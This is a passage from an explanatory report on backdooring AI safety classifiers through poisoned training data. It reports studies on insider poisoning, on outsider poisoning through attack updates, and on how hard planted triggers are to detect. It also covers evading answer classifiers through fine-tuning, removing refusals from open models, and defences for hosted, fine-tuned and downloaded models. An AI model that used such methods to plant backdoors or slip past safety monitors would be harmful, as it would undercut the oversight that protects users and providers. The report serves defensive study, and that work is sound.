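A guardrail classifier also learns from examples, so someone can poison its training data. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied how an insider could plant a backdoor that makes a classifier pass harmful text. About 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant one in a classifier built on an open model with 8 billion parameters, whether the training set had about 8,000 examples or 33,000.

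They repeated the experiment with training data from one of Anthropic's internal classifiers. With 32 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked on 67 of 100 harmful texts, and with 128 it worked on all 100, though they trained only one classifier for each number of poisoned examples. The poisoned classifiers did about as well as normal ones on fixed collections of attacks, so a company relying on such tests could deploy one without noticing the backdoor. Human testers who adapt their attacks might find a weakness that the fixed collections missed.

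Bowers and colleagues recommend restricting access to the training data. Checking all the labels should help too, because these poisoned examples are harmful texts marked harmless. A second classifier trained on other data could find many of them. Bowers and colleagues left such checks for later work.

Outsiders can also poison a classifier if a company keeps updating it with newly discovered attacks, as Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison*. Companies that download a classifier often can't check its training data. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists in-house data among the training sources of several well-known classifiers, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma.

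Testing a finished classifier for triggers works only some of the time. In *ToxScreen* (2026), planted triggers made three safety classifiers pass 83% to 100% of unsafe prompts, and the triggers stood out when the researchers compared each classifier with a clean copy. In a fourth classifier, 97% of random strings also reversed the verdict, so the real trigger did not stand out. Using two classifiers from different developers is a sensible precaution because an attacker would then usually have to poison both.

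### Hosted, fine-tuned and downloaded models

How much protection classifiers give depends on who runs the model.

| Setting | Likely source of poisoned data | Who controls the classifiers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Contractors or public data | The provider | Harmful text that the classifiers miss |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The customer's training file | Mainly the provider | The customer can change how the model answers |
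| Downloaded model | Data used by any earlier trainer | Whoever runs the model | There may be no classifier |

The provider of a hosted model is in the strongest position to use classifiers, because every request and answer passes through its systems and users can't switch the classifiers off. But users can try again. If a classifier catches 95% of harmful exchanges and attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and the provider can suspend an account long before the twentieth. It can also search blocked requests for a repeated phrase that may be the trigger.

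A provider that offers fine-tuning can run the same classifiers on its customers' models. This protects an honest customer who has unknowingly uploaded a poisoned dataset, even if the check on the training data found nothing. Dishonest customers are harder to guard against. *Trojan-Speak* reports that people with fine-tuning access can train a model to answer in ways that an answer classifier fails to recognise. The provider should also expect more false alarms from specialists such as chemical companies, whose ordinary questions are much closer to the forbidden topics than most people's are.

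Developers cannot stop people who download an open-weight model from running it without classifiers. But someone who wants harmful answers from their own copy has little use for a backdoor, because they can fine-tune it to stop refusing, as Qi and colleagues did with six updates on openly harmful data.

The backdoor is a greater danger to an honest company that downloads a poisoned model and offers it to the public, because anyone who knows the trigger can then misuse the company's service. Such a company has good reason to add classifiers, and cost is a weak excuse for leaving them out. The smallest Qwen3Guard model has 0.6 billion parameters and is free to use. In its developer's tests on English prompts, it had an average F1 score of 88.1, compared with 90.0 for the 8-billion-parameter version.
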